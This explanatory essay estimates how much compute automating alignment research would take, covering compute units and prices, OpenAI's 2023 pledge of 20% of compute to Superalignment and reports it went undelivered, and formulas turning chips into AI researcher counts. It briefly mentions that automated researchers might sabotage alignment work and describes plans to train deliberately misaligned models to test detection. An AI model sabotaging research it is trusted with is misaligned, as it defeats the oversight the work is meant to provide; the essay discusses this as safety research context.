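# How Much Compute Would Automating Alignment Research Take?

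## What is being estimated, and in what units

Alignment research is the part of AI safety that tries to get AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend, and to find out whether they do. Much of it resembles ordinary experimental science, in which researchers train a model in a particular way, test how it behaves, and try to explain or correct what they see. Another part is closer to philosophy, where people check arguments mainly by thinking hard about them.

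Some researchers want AI systems to do most of this work. An automated alignment researcher (AAR) is an AI agent that proposes, runs and interprets alignment experiments with little human direction. The usual argument for building AARs is about speed, and Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, made it in a 2025 essay. If AI labor massively speeds up capabilities research (making models more capable), but making those models safe still depends on humans, who are slow and scarce, the humans will probably run out of time. Carlsmith's goal is AI that does alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He takes the idea from Jan Leike, who in 2022 called such a system a minimum viable product for alignment.

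This plan could fail for reasons unrelated to compute. The AIs might sabotage the research, or people might be unable to tell good research from bad. But Carlsmith also describes a more ordinary failure, in which a lab has AIs that are good enough but doesn't give them enough time, staff, money or compute. He calls such practical failures "extremely serious" and admits he has no fancy response to them. The risk of this kind of failure is a reason to ask how much compute would be enough.

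### Thinking, experiments and training

Compute is the computing work that AI chips do. Estimates of the compute needed for automated research usually combine several uses, so it helps to separate them first.

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Inference compute is the compute used to run a trained model. An AAR uses it to process every token it reads or writes, including papers, code and its own reasoning about results. In the tests behind *Reasoning Shift* (2026), a paper on how surrounding text shortens models' reasoning, a model typically wrote 5,000 to 30,000 tokens on a single question.

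Experiment compute goes into the training runs and tests that human or AI researchers launch. Training compute produces the models themselves and includes the final training run, which makes the version a company releases.

A small hypothetical project uses all of these. An AAR is studying whether training a model to flatter its users also makes it hide its own coding mistakes. Reading thirty papers, planning the study and writing the code take inference compute. The AAR then trains twenty copies of a small existing model a little further on different amounts of flattering text, and gives each copy a thousand coding tasks. Both steps use experiment compute. Creating the AAR and the small model in the first place took training compute. The project adds to that total only if the laboratory changes how it trains its next model as a result.

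The twenty extra rounds of training are technically training and the twenty thousand coding tasks are technically inference, but both count as experiment compute because a researcher launched them to learn something. The word "inference" causes a fair amount of confusion because company accounts normally use it for serving paying customers, while an AAR's thinking is inference that no customer pays for.

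The chips can mostly switch between these jobs, so a laboratory has to choose. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes research as needing both researchers to supply ideas worth testing and compute to find out which ones work. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a 2025 projection of how a leading AI company would divide its chips, AI researchers' thinking takes only 5–10% of the company's compute, while experiments take 35% and making synthetic training data takes another 20%. Experiments therefore need 3.5 to 7 times as much compute as the thinking does. The forecast covers AI development in general, and the ratio could be different for alignment research. Still, an estimate that counts only the tokens AI researchers use may leave out most of the compute required.

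### GPU-hours, H100-equivalents and prices

Most AI computing runs on graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar chips. A GPU-hour is one such chip running for one hour, so a hundred chips running for ten hours make 1,000 GPU-hours. The unit is incomplete because a new chip does far more work in an hour than an old one.

Compute estimates commonly convert different chips into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-center chip. In *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips and spending, divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. For chips that can't do 8-bit arithmetic, it uses 16-bit performance. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, or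 H100e. H100e measures the size of a fleet, and multiplying it by running time gives the work done in H100-hours, so one H100e running for a year gives 8,760 H100-hours.

Peak arithmetic is a poor guide to some kinds of work, including running AI agents. Jason Li of Epoch argues for also comparing chips on memory and on the links between them (Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). On Li's index, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A promise of 20,000 H100e therefore provides noticeably more AI researchers if the chips are recent.

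Turning compute into money takes another step. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this equation for training runs:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. Denain and Wu use a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At 25% utilization, an experiment that needs 10²² operations takes about 11,200 GPU-hours on such chips, which costs about $22,500 at $2 an hour. But they allow utilization to range from 15% to 35% for ordinary training, and the hourly price from $1.50 to $3.00, so the same experiment could cost between $12,000 and $56,000.

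Prices vary between customers by even more than that range. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) gives an average list price of $8 an hour for an H100 at the three biggest cloud providers in September 2026. A million dollars buys 125,000 hours at that price and 667,000 hours at $1.50. Large AI companies sign long contracts and presumably pay close to the lower price, but an academic group renting a few chips by the hour may not.

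Researchers outside the big laboratories often don't rent chips. They send text to a company's model through an application programming interface (API) and pay an API price, which companies quote in dollars per million tokens. Tokens the model writes cost more than tokens it reads. *Reasoning Shift* reports some of its compute in dollars and some in GPU-hours, which are awkward to compare. Its main tests went through an API and cost several hundred dollars, while its follow-up analyses took at most 1,000 GPU-hours on local Nvidia A100s, an older chip. At even a dollar an hour, that upper bound would come to more than the cost of the main tests, but the dollar figure alone doesn't show this.

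An API price is an unreliable basis for estimating the number of chips behind it, partly because large buyers don't pay list prices. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices and warns that outsiders can't see most discounts for bulk work, repeated text and long-term contracts. One model in his data had three different prices at release. A price also includes whatever profit or loss the seller has decided to take.

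The cost of a token also depends heavily on how busy the chips are. Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, ran an open model, Mixtral 8x7B, on a pair of H100s that rent for $13.96 an hour. A million output tokens cost $15.25 with one request arriving per second and $0.87 with 25. The model, hardware and rent were the same in both tests, but the chips were underused for much of the first. A large, steady fleet of AARs would probably keep its chips busy and have token costs near the lower figure, so a small trial can make automated research look much more expensive than it would be at scale.

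The price per token is different from the price per finished piece of work, since a model with a low price per token may use many tokens. Zhu estimates that the price per token for a given level of ability fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. When he tried to measure the price per completed task, he couldn't establish from his data that it had fallen at all. He applied a single measurement of token use to all the earlier months, so this is weak evidence that task prices stayed flat. It is still a decent reason to distrust forecasts that extend the token trend to the cost of research.

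### A share of what?

Laboratories tend to describe their commitments as compute shares, meaning the percentage of some stated total that goes to one purpose. You can learn almost nothing from the percentage without the total.

Suppose a laboratory has contracts for 100,000 H100e on the day it promises 20% of its compute to alignment. Over the next year its fleet averages 400,000 H100e, and the year after that 1,600,000. Half the fleet serves customers and half does research and development (R&D). Here is what the promise could mean, in H100e running all year:

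| 20% of… | First year | Second year | Share of the whole fleet in the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| compute secured by the day of the promise | 20,000 | 20,000 | 1.25% |
| research compute in that year | 40,000 | 160,000 | 10% |
| all compute in that year | 80,000 | 320,000 | 20% |

At $2 per GPU-hour, the second-year bill would be about $350 million, $2.8 billion or $5.6 billion, and all three fit the headline "20% of compute". Under the smallest reading, if the laboratory spreads one year's use of those 20,000 chips over four years, alignment researchers get the equivalent of only 5,000 chips at any one time.

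The invented growth rate is roughly the real one. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute at 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Anthropic's spending has grown similarly. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* gives the company's spending on compute and infrastructure as $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If Anthropic had promised 20% of its 2023 spending, it could have met that promise with less than one day's spending in the third quarter of 2026.

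The share of compute that goes to research also differs between companies. By Epoch AI's reading of reported figures, OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for R&D and half for serving customers. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on R&D and less than a third on serving customers (Downing 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). So 20% of research compute is a larger share of total compute at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

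The total for research compute depends partly on whether it includes the final training runs of released models. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and that only about a tenth of it paid for those runs, so including them makes the total slightly larger. The choice matters more at MiniMax, a smaller Chinese company, where the final runs made up 22.6% of R&D compute spending. Accounting can also change the total. Epoch AI traces OpenAI's 2024 figures to press reports of $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Training and research add up to $4 billion in those reports, and spreading the research cost may explain some of the difference from $5 billion.

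A share of spending can also differ from a share of computing done. Denain and Wu point out that research tends to use chips less efficiently than a final training run, because experiments fail, need debugging and have to wait for one another. A team with 20% of the chips might perform well under 20% of the arithmetic. Outsiders can rarely check any of this, although compute allocation is one of the three measurements that Anthropic has started to publish, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

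### Top-down and bottom-up estimates

Estimates of the compute needed to automate alignment research can be top-down or bottom-up. In the top-down approach, a laboratory promises a fraction of its compute, then works out what to do with it. The best-known example is OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of its compute. A bottom-up estimate multiplies the number of AI researchers the job needs by the compute each one uses for thinking and experiments.

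To compare the two, suppose the invented laboratory's managers want 10,000 AARs, and each needs one H100e to run and five more for its experiments, a ratio in the middle of the range that the AI 2027 forecast implies. The bottom-up estimate is then 60,000 H100e. In the first year, that is more than 20% of research compute but less than 20% of all compute. By the second year, 20% of either would be more than twice what is needed, but 20% of the compute secured on the day of the promise would still cover only a third.

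If each AAR needs only one H100e for experiments, because more of its work is reading, arguing and checking, the total drops to 20,000 H100e, and even the lowest reading of the promise is enough. The AI is the same in both cases, and the total falls by a factor of three only because of a different guess about how much of alignment research is experimental. Carlsmith's division between empirical and conceptual work suggests that the true figure varies a lot from one project to the next.

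The number of AI researchers is an even less certain input. Estimators often express it in researcher-equivalents, each being the amount of AI work that matches one full-time human researcher, so somebody has to judge what counts as a match. They also need some idea of how much research would make advanced AI safe, and Carlsmith says only that it might be a huge amount. A top-down estimate avoids both problems, since a laboratory can promise a fifth of its chips without estimating how many researchers it needs. But the promise, even if kept, doesn't show whether a fifth is enough.

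## OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of its compute

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a new team that would work out how humans could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of alignment, led it with Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist. Their announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. They aimed to solve its core technical challenges in the same four years, by July 2027.

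The plan depended on compute because Leike and Sutskever wanted to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and run it at large scale to work out how to align systems smarter than itself. They first had to be able to trust it, so they planned to train it with help from other AI systems that point out mistakes to human judges, then search automatically for bad behavior and signs of trouble inside the model. They would also train some models to be misaligned on purpose, to see whether their tests detected the misalignment.

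In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), an episode of a podcast on AI risk, Leike said he expected the team to have about 30 people by the end of the year and probably never more than a hundred, alongside millions of "virtual people". He wanted the AIs to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks, because if humans still have to do 1% of the work, output can rise only about a hundredfold. The team could then add researchers by buying more GPUs.

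The 20% was a share of the compute OpenAI had "secured". Leike told Filan that this meant everything the company could use at that moment plus everything it had on order. The announcement doesn't give the total in chips, power or dollars, or a schedule for using the compute over the four years.

Many people understood the pledge as simpler and larger than it was. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Leike for the 80,000 Hours podcast that summer, told listeners that the project would get 20% of OpenAI's computational resources. The South China Morning Post reported that OpenAI would dedicate 20% of the compute "it has secured over the next four years". That wording leaves out "to date", so it seems to include chips the company hadn't bought yet.

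### Why a fifth

When OpenAI announced the pledge, it did not explain how it had arrived at 20%. Filan asked Leike why the figure wasn't 5% or 80%. Leike answered that it had to be large enough to show that OpenAI was serious, but that a much larger number would have made people doubt that the company could keep the pledge and still train leading models. Neither limit depended on the size of the alignment problem. Leike said "we don't really know" how much compute the work would need. It might be much less than 20%, he said, or a lot more, in which case he would have to go back and ask for it.

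Leike did give Filan one number that could have been the basis for a bottom-up estimate. If AI progress became very fast, he wanted automated researchers that could do thousands of years of work every week. A thousand years of work a week is the output of about 52,000 people. Leike didn't say how many chips that would take, and in 2023 he could hardly have done so. His team had tried to use GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for alignment research and found it "just not very useful". There was no working automated alignment researcher whose compute use anyone could measure. An honest estimate would have had an enormous range, and I suspect most companies would rather announce a round number.

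Leike defended the figure mostly by pointing to its size. He posted that it was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). He told Filan that it was definitely the largest single investment in alignment so far, and plausibly larger than all the others combined. Sutskever also signed the announcement, but Leike gave the reasons for choosing a fifth.

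Wiblin passed on a harder question from a skeptical listener, who asked whether OpenAI, even if it was investing more in alignment, was increasing its investment in capabilities by much more. Leike replied that the right comparison was with earlier spending on alignment, and that the pledge was a lot more than a threefold increase on that. This is a reasonable way to show that a company has changed its mind about alignment, but it doesn't answer the listener's question. If the worry is that safety work will fall behind capabilities research, as Carlsmith argues it might, the important comparison is with spending on capabilities.

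### What a fifth of the 2023 total is worth later

Wiblin also raised with Leike a point some others had made, that 20% of the compute secured so far might end up small next to all of OpenAI's future compute. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Friar (2026), reports in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that the company's compute, measured by electrical power, was 0.2 gigawatts (GW) in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is 0.04 GW, which is 7% of the 2024 figure and 2% of the 2025 figure.

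Power understates the growth in compute, because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. Measured in H100 equivalents, OpenAI's fleet has grown about fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggests a similar rise in 2026, which would take the fleet from 1.7 million to around 6.8 million.

How much of this the pledge covered depends on how OpenAI meant to spread the compute over the four years. Jeremy Kahn, an editor at Fortune, reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) that, according to one person who knew the team's work, the team never learned whether the compute was due "20% each year for four years", "5% a year for four years", or even 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and the bulk in the fourth.

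Chip orders add more uncertainty about how much compute OpenAI had "secured" in July 2023. The total was about 100,000 H100e if it included only chips that arrived by the end of that year, and about 400,000 if it included everything that arrived by the end of 2024. The table lists the H100e that alignment would get under each combination, and their share of OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of each year.

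| Reading of the pledge | H100e for alignment | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year of 100,000 | 5,000 | 5% | 1.3% | 0.3% | 0.07% |
| 20% a year of 100,000, or 5% a year of 400,000 | 20,000 | 20% | 5% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 20% a year of 400,000 | 80,000 | – | 20% | 4.7% | 1.2% |

The bottom row has no entry for 2023 because most of those chips wouldn't have arrived yet. Even on that row, alignment ends up with about 1% of the fleet. On the top row, the entire four-year pledge equals 20,000 H100e running for one year, which OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2026 could match in about a day.

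The 400,000 isn't necessarily an upper limit either, since a company can order far more chips than it has running. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) reports that the company has already passed its target of securing 10 GW in the United States. A 20% share of the compute "secured to date" that spring would have been over 2 GW, more than the 1.9 GW OpenAI had running in total at the start of the year.

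Filan also asked whether the alignment work would keep its 20% as new chips came in. Leike said it depended on how things went, but he was optimistic that he could get more compute if he had a good way to use it.

### What the team received

In May 2024, Kahn reported that OpenAI had never delivered the promised compute, citing six people familiar with the team's work. They said the team got its chips through OpenAI's ordinary compute budget, which the company reviews every quarter, and that the amount was far below 20% of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

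Between the quarterly meetings, OpenAI researchers can ask for extra capacity, known inside the company as "flex" compute. Kahn's sources said that leadership routinely turned down such requests from the Superalignment team. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among the people who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn.

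In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model successfully supervised a stronger one, a small-scale version of people supervising a superintelligence. But one of the sources said the shortage of compute had held up the team's more ambitious ideas.

The sources disagreed about when the trouble started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, as a board member, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff revolted, Altman came back, and Sutskever never returned to work, so the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue successfully for its share of the chips. Another source said the problems had been there from the beginning. I find the second account more worrying, if it's correct, because a falling-out between executives would be bad luck, while a shortage from the first month suggests that the pledge never reached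 the people who divided up the compute.

Leike resigned in May 2024, two days after Sutskever's departure. He wrote publicly that "sometimes we were struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to products. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other jobs in the company. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it had merged the researchers into its wider research arm. Holmes thought critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority.

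According to a summary by Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the Superalignment team had received only around 1–2% of OpenAI's compute, and on the oldest hardware.

This evidence is not conclusive. Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some of them presumably left unhappy. They had reason to stay anonymous, since OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back the vested equity of former staff who criticized it. Leike spoke under his own name, but he only mentioned a shortage and didn't say what fraction of the pledge had arrived. Some of the same people may also have talked to both publications, so the New Yorker's figure might not be independent confirmation. Still, six people told Kahn that the team got nowhere near 20%, and OpenAI didn't give him a number in response.

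If OpenAI's fleet was growing fourfold a year, it averaged about 100,000 H100e between the announcement and the team's end, so the team's 1–2% was 1,000 to 2,000 H100e. The smallest requirement in the table is 5,000. If the percentage counts chips rather than computing power, the old hardware makes the gap wider, because an Nvidia A100, the model before the H100, has only about a third of its peak speed. So the team apparently got less than half of what it was due under the smallest schedule that spreads the compute evenly. Of the readings that Kahn's source listed, that leaves only the one in which most of the compute comes at the end.

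### OpenAI's reply

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike's resignation with a joint post. They thanked him and wrote that the company had to keep "elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". The approach they described put more weight on testing the models OpenAI was developing than on theoretical work about future ones.

Two months later, five US senators wrote to Altman. They first asked whether OpenAI planned to honor its commitment to give 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). If so, they wanted to know what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage it was actually giving.

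Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied at the end of July, and NDTV reported that he promised to keep to the 20%. His claim was narrower than the senators' question. He wrote that OpenAI had committed at least 20% of the computing resources it "had secured" to AI safety over a multi-year period, and that it was still upholding the commitment. He added that the company had always intended this for safety work across OpenAI, not for one particular team. He didn't say how much compute safety work had used so far.

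Altman posted his own version the next day, without the restriction to compute already secured. He wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company", as quoted by NDTV. Read literally, that would have meant about 340,000 H100e by the end of 2025, seventeen times the middle row of the table. Altman said he was repeating the promise of the previous July, so he probably didn't mean to make a new and much larger one, though anyone who read only his post would reasonably think he had.

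### Whether both accounts can be true

Taken literally, both accounts can be true. Kahn's sources were talking about one team over ten months, and Kwon about the whole company over several years. OpenAI could have kept the team short of chips and still be on course to use the promised amount of compute for safety by July 2027.

Statements from 2023 partly support Kwon on who was supposed to get the compute. Leike and Sutskever wrote that they were dedicating it to the problem of superintelligence alignment and that they expected many teams to contribute. When Wiblin suggested that the new team must have an extremely high amount of compute per person, Leike replied that the compute was for solving the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team". He said he could imagine his team developing a method and another team, better at running things at scale, then using a lot of the compute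 on it. These remarks are good evidence because Leike made them before there was any dispute.

Kwon's claim about what the compute was for is less well supported. AI safety is much broader than aligning superintelligence. The announcement describes much of the rest, including the safety of ChatGPT, misuse, bias and disinformation, as separate work that OpenAI was already doing, and the new team's research as an addition to it. Leike told Filan that more than a hundred people, perhaps hundreds, on other teams were working on aligning the company's current models.

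If all of that counts toward the pledge, OpenAI could have met it without giving superintelligence alignment any additional chips. In the middle row of the table, the company would have needed to use 5% of its fleet for safety work of every kind at the end of 2024, and 1.2% a year later. A company that trains its products to refuse dangerous requests and monitors them for abuse might already use that much for those purposes.

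Timing is a better defense for OpenAI. In the timetable that Leike gave Filan, the team would know by mid-2025 which techniques could align an automated researcher, would mostly have finished building one by mid-2026, and would spend the last year using it. The automated researcher couldn't use any compute until it was built, and 25 people would have struggled to make good use of 20,000 H100e, or 800 each. Leike said the team still had a lot of work to do to figure out how to use the compute wisely. Starting at 1–2% and leaving most of the compute for the final year would have been sensible.

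That doesn't explain the refusals. By Kahn's account, the team asked for more chips for specific projects, and leadership said no while the team was still far below 20% by any interpretation. Leike had told Wiblin he was pretty confident that a good plan would get him more than the original pledge. If OpenAI was saving compute for a big final year, somebody should have been able to tell the team. Instead, OpenAI closed the team in the first of the four years, and Kwon's letter doesn't specify when the larger amounts would begin.

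I think Kahn's sources are probably right about the team. Kwon's claim about the company may also be true, but only if safety is defined so broadly that the pledge is almost meaningless as a commitment to automated alignment research.

### Later evidence, and the trouble with an unmeasured share

OpenAI's priorities came up again in 2026, when a federal court in Oakland heard Elon Musk's lawsuit over whether the company had abandoned its founding mission. Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher who left in 2024 after OpenAI had disbanded her team too, testified that it had become "more like a product-focused organization", according to a summary by NeuronFeed. Her testimony fits Leike's complaint about products but wasn't about compute. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that the jury sided with OpenAI, but we can't learn much about the pledge from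 the verdict because the case wasn't about it.

In testimony reported by Epoch AI, Brockman put OpenAI's 2026 compute spending at $50 billion, triple the previous year's. At $2 per GPU-hour, 20,000 H100e cost about $350 million a year, or 0.7% of that. OpenAI could now easily afford most versions of its 2023 pledge. But Altman doesn't seem to be planning to commit a fifth of OpenAI's compute by any measure. Tech Brew reports that he told the New Yorker OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

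The pledge was worded so vaguely that even the team couldn't work out how much compute it was owed. In May 2024 it might have been owed 1,000 or 80,000 H100e, depending on the schedule and on what counted as secured, so leadership could turn down a request without clearly breaking a promise. The senators couldn't work it out either. Because the wording didn't require OpenAI to show any progress before 2027, Kwon could answer their request for a percentage by saying that OpenAI was upholding its commitment.

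OpenAI could have fixed most of this with a few more sentences in the announcement, naming a minimum number of H100-hours for each year, listing the kinds of work that counted, and promising to publish what it had used. Publishing the total would have revealed something about the size of OpenAI's fleet to competitors, but an outside auditor could have solved that problem. A rigid quota might also have wasted chips on a team that wasn't ready for them, which OpenAI could have addressed by setting the quota low in the early years.

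The 20% figure was vague, but it gave a reporter and five senators something specific to ask about, which a general promise to take safety seriously wouldn't have done. It may also have helped Leike recruit machine learning researchers who had never worked on alignment. But OpenAI allocated chips through its quarterly budget, and by all six of Kahn's accounts, that budget never included the 20%.

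## From chips to a number of AI researchers

Under the middle reading of its 2023 pledge, OpenAI owed alignment about 20,000 H100e. Turning a stock of chips like that into a number of AI researchers takes one division. The total text the chips can write in a second goes on top, and the text that one working copy of the model writes in a second goes underneath:

copies = share × chips × utilization × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per copy

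"Chips" means the laboratory's whole fleet, measured in H100e, and "share" is the fraction of it that runs the AI researchers, excluding the chips that run their experiments. "Tokens per second per chip" is a chip's output at peak speed, which utilization then scales down.

The number of tokens a chip can write per second depends on the size of the model. An H100 peaks at about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run, and guessed that GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model, needs 100 to 600 billion operations to write one token. Epoch assumed that the model uses 50 to 300 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) for each token, at two operations per parameter. At 400 billion operations per token, an H100 would peak at 5,000 tokens a second.

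Chips usually run language models at far below their peak speed, partly because they spend so much time fetching data from memory. Epoch AI assumed a utilization of 5% to 30%. At 10%, an H100 generates 500 tokens a second. Epoch AI's median estimate is close to this, at about 460 tokens a second for each of the 480,000 H100e it thought OpenAI was using to run models. That median also draws on ChatGPT's traffic of roughly 4 billion messages a day, so it doesn't depend only on guesses about chips.

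Now suppose a laboratory has 2 million H100e, slightly more than OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and gives 1% of them to AARs that each write 50 tokens a second:

0.01 × 2,000,000 × 0.10 × 5,000 ÷ 50 = 200,000 copies

This is probably a bit high, because the formula counts only writing. AARs also use chips to read papers, code and their own earlier notes. Epoch AI accounts for reading and writing separately when it estimates how many tokens per second all the world's chips could produce.

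### Hours and quality of work

Two hundred thousand copies are not the same as 200,000 researchers. A copy can work longer hours than a person, and it gets a different amount done in each hour. Two more factors cover this:

researcher-equivalents = copies × (hours a copy works per year ÷ 2,000) × human hours of work done per AAR-hour

A full-time researcher works about 2,000 hours a year, while an AI copy that runs nonstop works 8,760, so each copy works as many hours as about 4.4 researchers.

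The last factor is much harder to pin down, and Epoch AI estimated it in two ways. The first compares thinking speeds. People think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 30,000 tokens an hour. A copy writing 50 tokens a second produces 180,000 an hour, so it would do six hours of human thinking in each hour. The second uses software tasks from METR, a research group that tests what AI agents can do. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, so the same copy would do between 11 minutes and 1.8 hours of human work per hour.

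The 200,000 copies are therefore worth 5.3 million researcher-equivalents if tokens match human thoughts one for one, and between 160,000 and 1.6 million if the METR tasks are the better guide. Epoch AI found the same spread between the two methods for all of OpenAI's inference compute, and combined them into a median of 7 million digital workers, with a range from 400,000 to around 300 million. Dividing the chips' computing speed by that of a human brain, as some earlier estimates did, would have given only about 100,000.

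### Which inputs matter most

If an hour of research work takes 300,000 tokens, which is a middle guess, the hypothetical laboratory has about 530,000 researcher-equivalents. The table changes one input at a time. The ranges for utilization, operations and tokens come from Epoch AI. The low end for the share is 20,000 H100e as a fraction of OpenAI's projected fleet at the end of 2026, and the high end is the 20% pledge read literally.

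| Input | Middle value | Range | Researcher-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the fleet | 1% | 0.3% to 20% | 160,000 to 10.5 million |
| Fleet | 2 million H100e | 1 million to 6.8 million | 260,000 to 1.8 million |
| Utilization | 10% | 5% to 30% | 260,000 to 1.6 million |
| Operations per token | 400 billion | 600 billion to 100 billion | 350,000 to 2.1 million |
| Hours a copy works per year | 8,760 | 2,000 to 8,760 | 120,000 to 530,000 |
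| Tokens per hour of research work | 300,000 | 1 million to 30,000 | 160,000 to 5.3 million |
| Tokens per second per copy | 50 | 10 to 100 | 530,000 throughout |

The share has the widest range, but a laboratory can decide what it is. Among the inputs that nobody chooses, tokens per hour of research work matters most, and its high end is 33 times its low end. That range is probably too narrow, since both ends come from ordinary thinking and software tasks, and alignment research could be much harder than either.

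The speed of each copy drops out entirely. If the copies run twice as fast, the chips can support half as many, and the total work is the same. A headline number of copies can therefore go up or down tenfold without any change in how much research gets done, so it's worth checking the speed before comparing two fleets. (Speed does cost something in practice, as the AI 2027 forecast shows below.)

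The inputs also depend on one another. A bigger model needs more operations per token but may need fewer tokens to finish a piece of work. While a copy waits for a training run to finish, its chips can serve another copy, so the wait wastes compute only when the laboratory has no other work for those chips.

With the share fixed, setting every other input to its worst value gives about 6,000 researcher-equivalents, and setting them all to their best gives over 200 million. Neither extreme is likely, but a single number for how many AI researchers 1% of a fleet can run doesn't show how wide the range is.

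### The chips that trained the model

*Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* (Finnveden, 2023) uses a shortcut that avoids most of these inputs. Training a model means passing an enormous amount of text through it and adjusting it along the way, so the chips used for training already process tokens at a very high rate. When training ends, the laboratory can use the same chips to run copies of the model.

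The derivation is short. Suppose the model has p parameters, and processing one token takes k operations per parameter, or kp in total. Training on a token costs about three times as much, because after the model makes its prediction, working out the corrections takes about twice as many operations again. Training on D tokens therefore takes 3kpD operations. If the training lasts t seconds, the chips are doing 3kpD/t operations a second. A copy that writes r tokens a second needs kpr. Dividing one by the other gives

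copies = (3kpD/t) ÷ (kpr) = 3D/(t × r)

The model's size and the number and speed of the chips cancel out, leaving only how much text the model trained on, how long training took, and how fast each copy runs.

*We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* gives D as 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens for Meta's open model Llama 3. If training took 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and each copy writes 50 tokens a second, then (4.5 × 10¹³) ÷ (4.32 × 10⁸), or about 104,000 copies, could run the day after training ends. Doing the same training in 50 days on twice as many chips would allow twice as many copies.

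The formula also reproduces Finnveden's numbers. He assumes 20 training tokens per parameter, following the Chinchilla scaling laws, a 2022 result about the most efficient balance between model size and the amount of training text. A model with 10¹⁴ parameters then needs 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens. If training lasts a year (3 × 10⁷ seconds), 3D/t is 200 million tokens a second, as in his essay.

Finnveden's more cautious example starts from the world's computing capacity in early 2023, about 4 × 10²¹ operations a second, and gives a quarter of it to one year-long training run. That is enough to train a model with 1.1 × 10¹³ parameters on 2.2 × 10¹⁴ tokens. The formula gives 22 million tokens a second, and Finnveden gives 23 million. (The last step of his working uses 1.6 × 10¹³ parameters, which looks like a slip, since his answer only fits 1.1 × 10¹³.) If each copy runs at 50 tokens a second, that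 is around 500,000 copies.

He regards this as a rough lower bound on what the world could run. If human-level AI needs a larger training run, it will also need more text, which raises D and makes the fleet bigger. If a smaller run is enough, it would use only a small part of the world's chips, leaving plenty of others to run copies on.

Twenty-three million tokens a second is vastly more than the number of human AI researchers, and Epoch AI guesses that the leading laboratories employ about 10,000 people in total. If one token were worth one second of a researcher's thought, AIs would already be doing far more AI research than people. Finnveden therefore concludes that when AIs first contribute more to research than people do, each token will probably be worth far less than a researcher-second. The AIs will make up for it by thinking for a long time, splitting up tasks, or producing many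 answers and picking the best. He thinks this is fairly good news for safety, since people can follow a mediocre AI's work one step at a time.

The shortcut assumes that chips are as efficient at running a model as at training it, which seems wrong given the utilization figures. If chips reach 25% of peak performance in training but only 10% when running the model, the number of copies falls by a factor of 2.5. The shortcut also underestimates the number of copies by counting only the chips used for the final training run. That run used about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, so the remaining chips could run many more copies.

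### 1.5 million researchers for 15 months

In a companion essay the same year, Finnveden applied the estimate to alignment. He imagines a cautious coalition of AI developers with a lead of some months over everyone else. It keeps advancing until going further would carry a serious risk of AI takeover, then stops and puts all its AIs to work on alignment until its rivals catch up. He asks how much research the coalition could do in that time.

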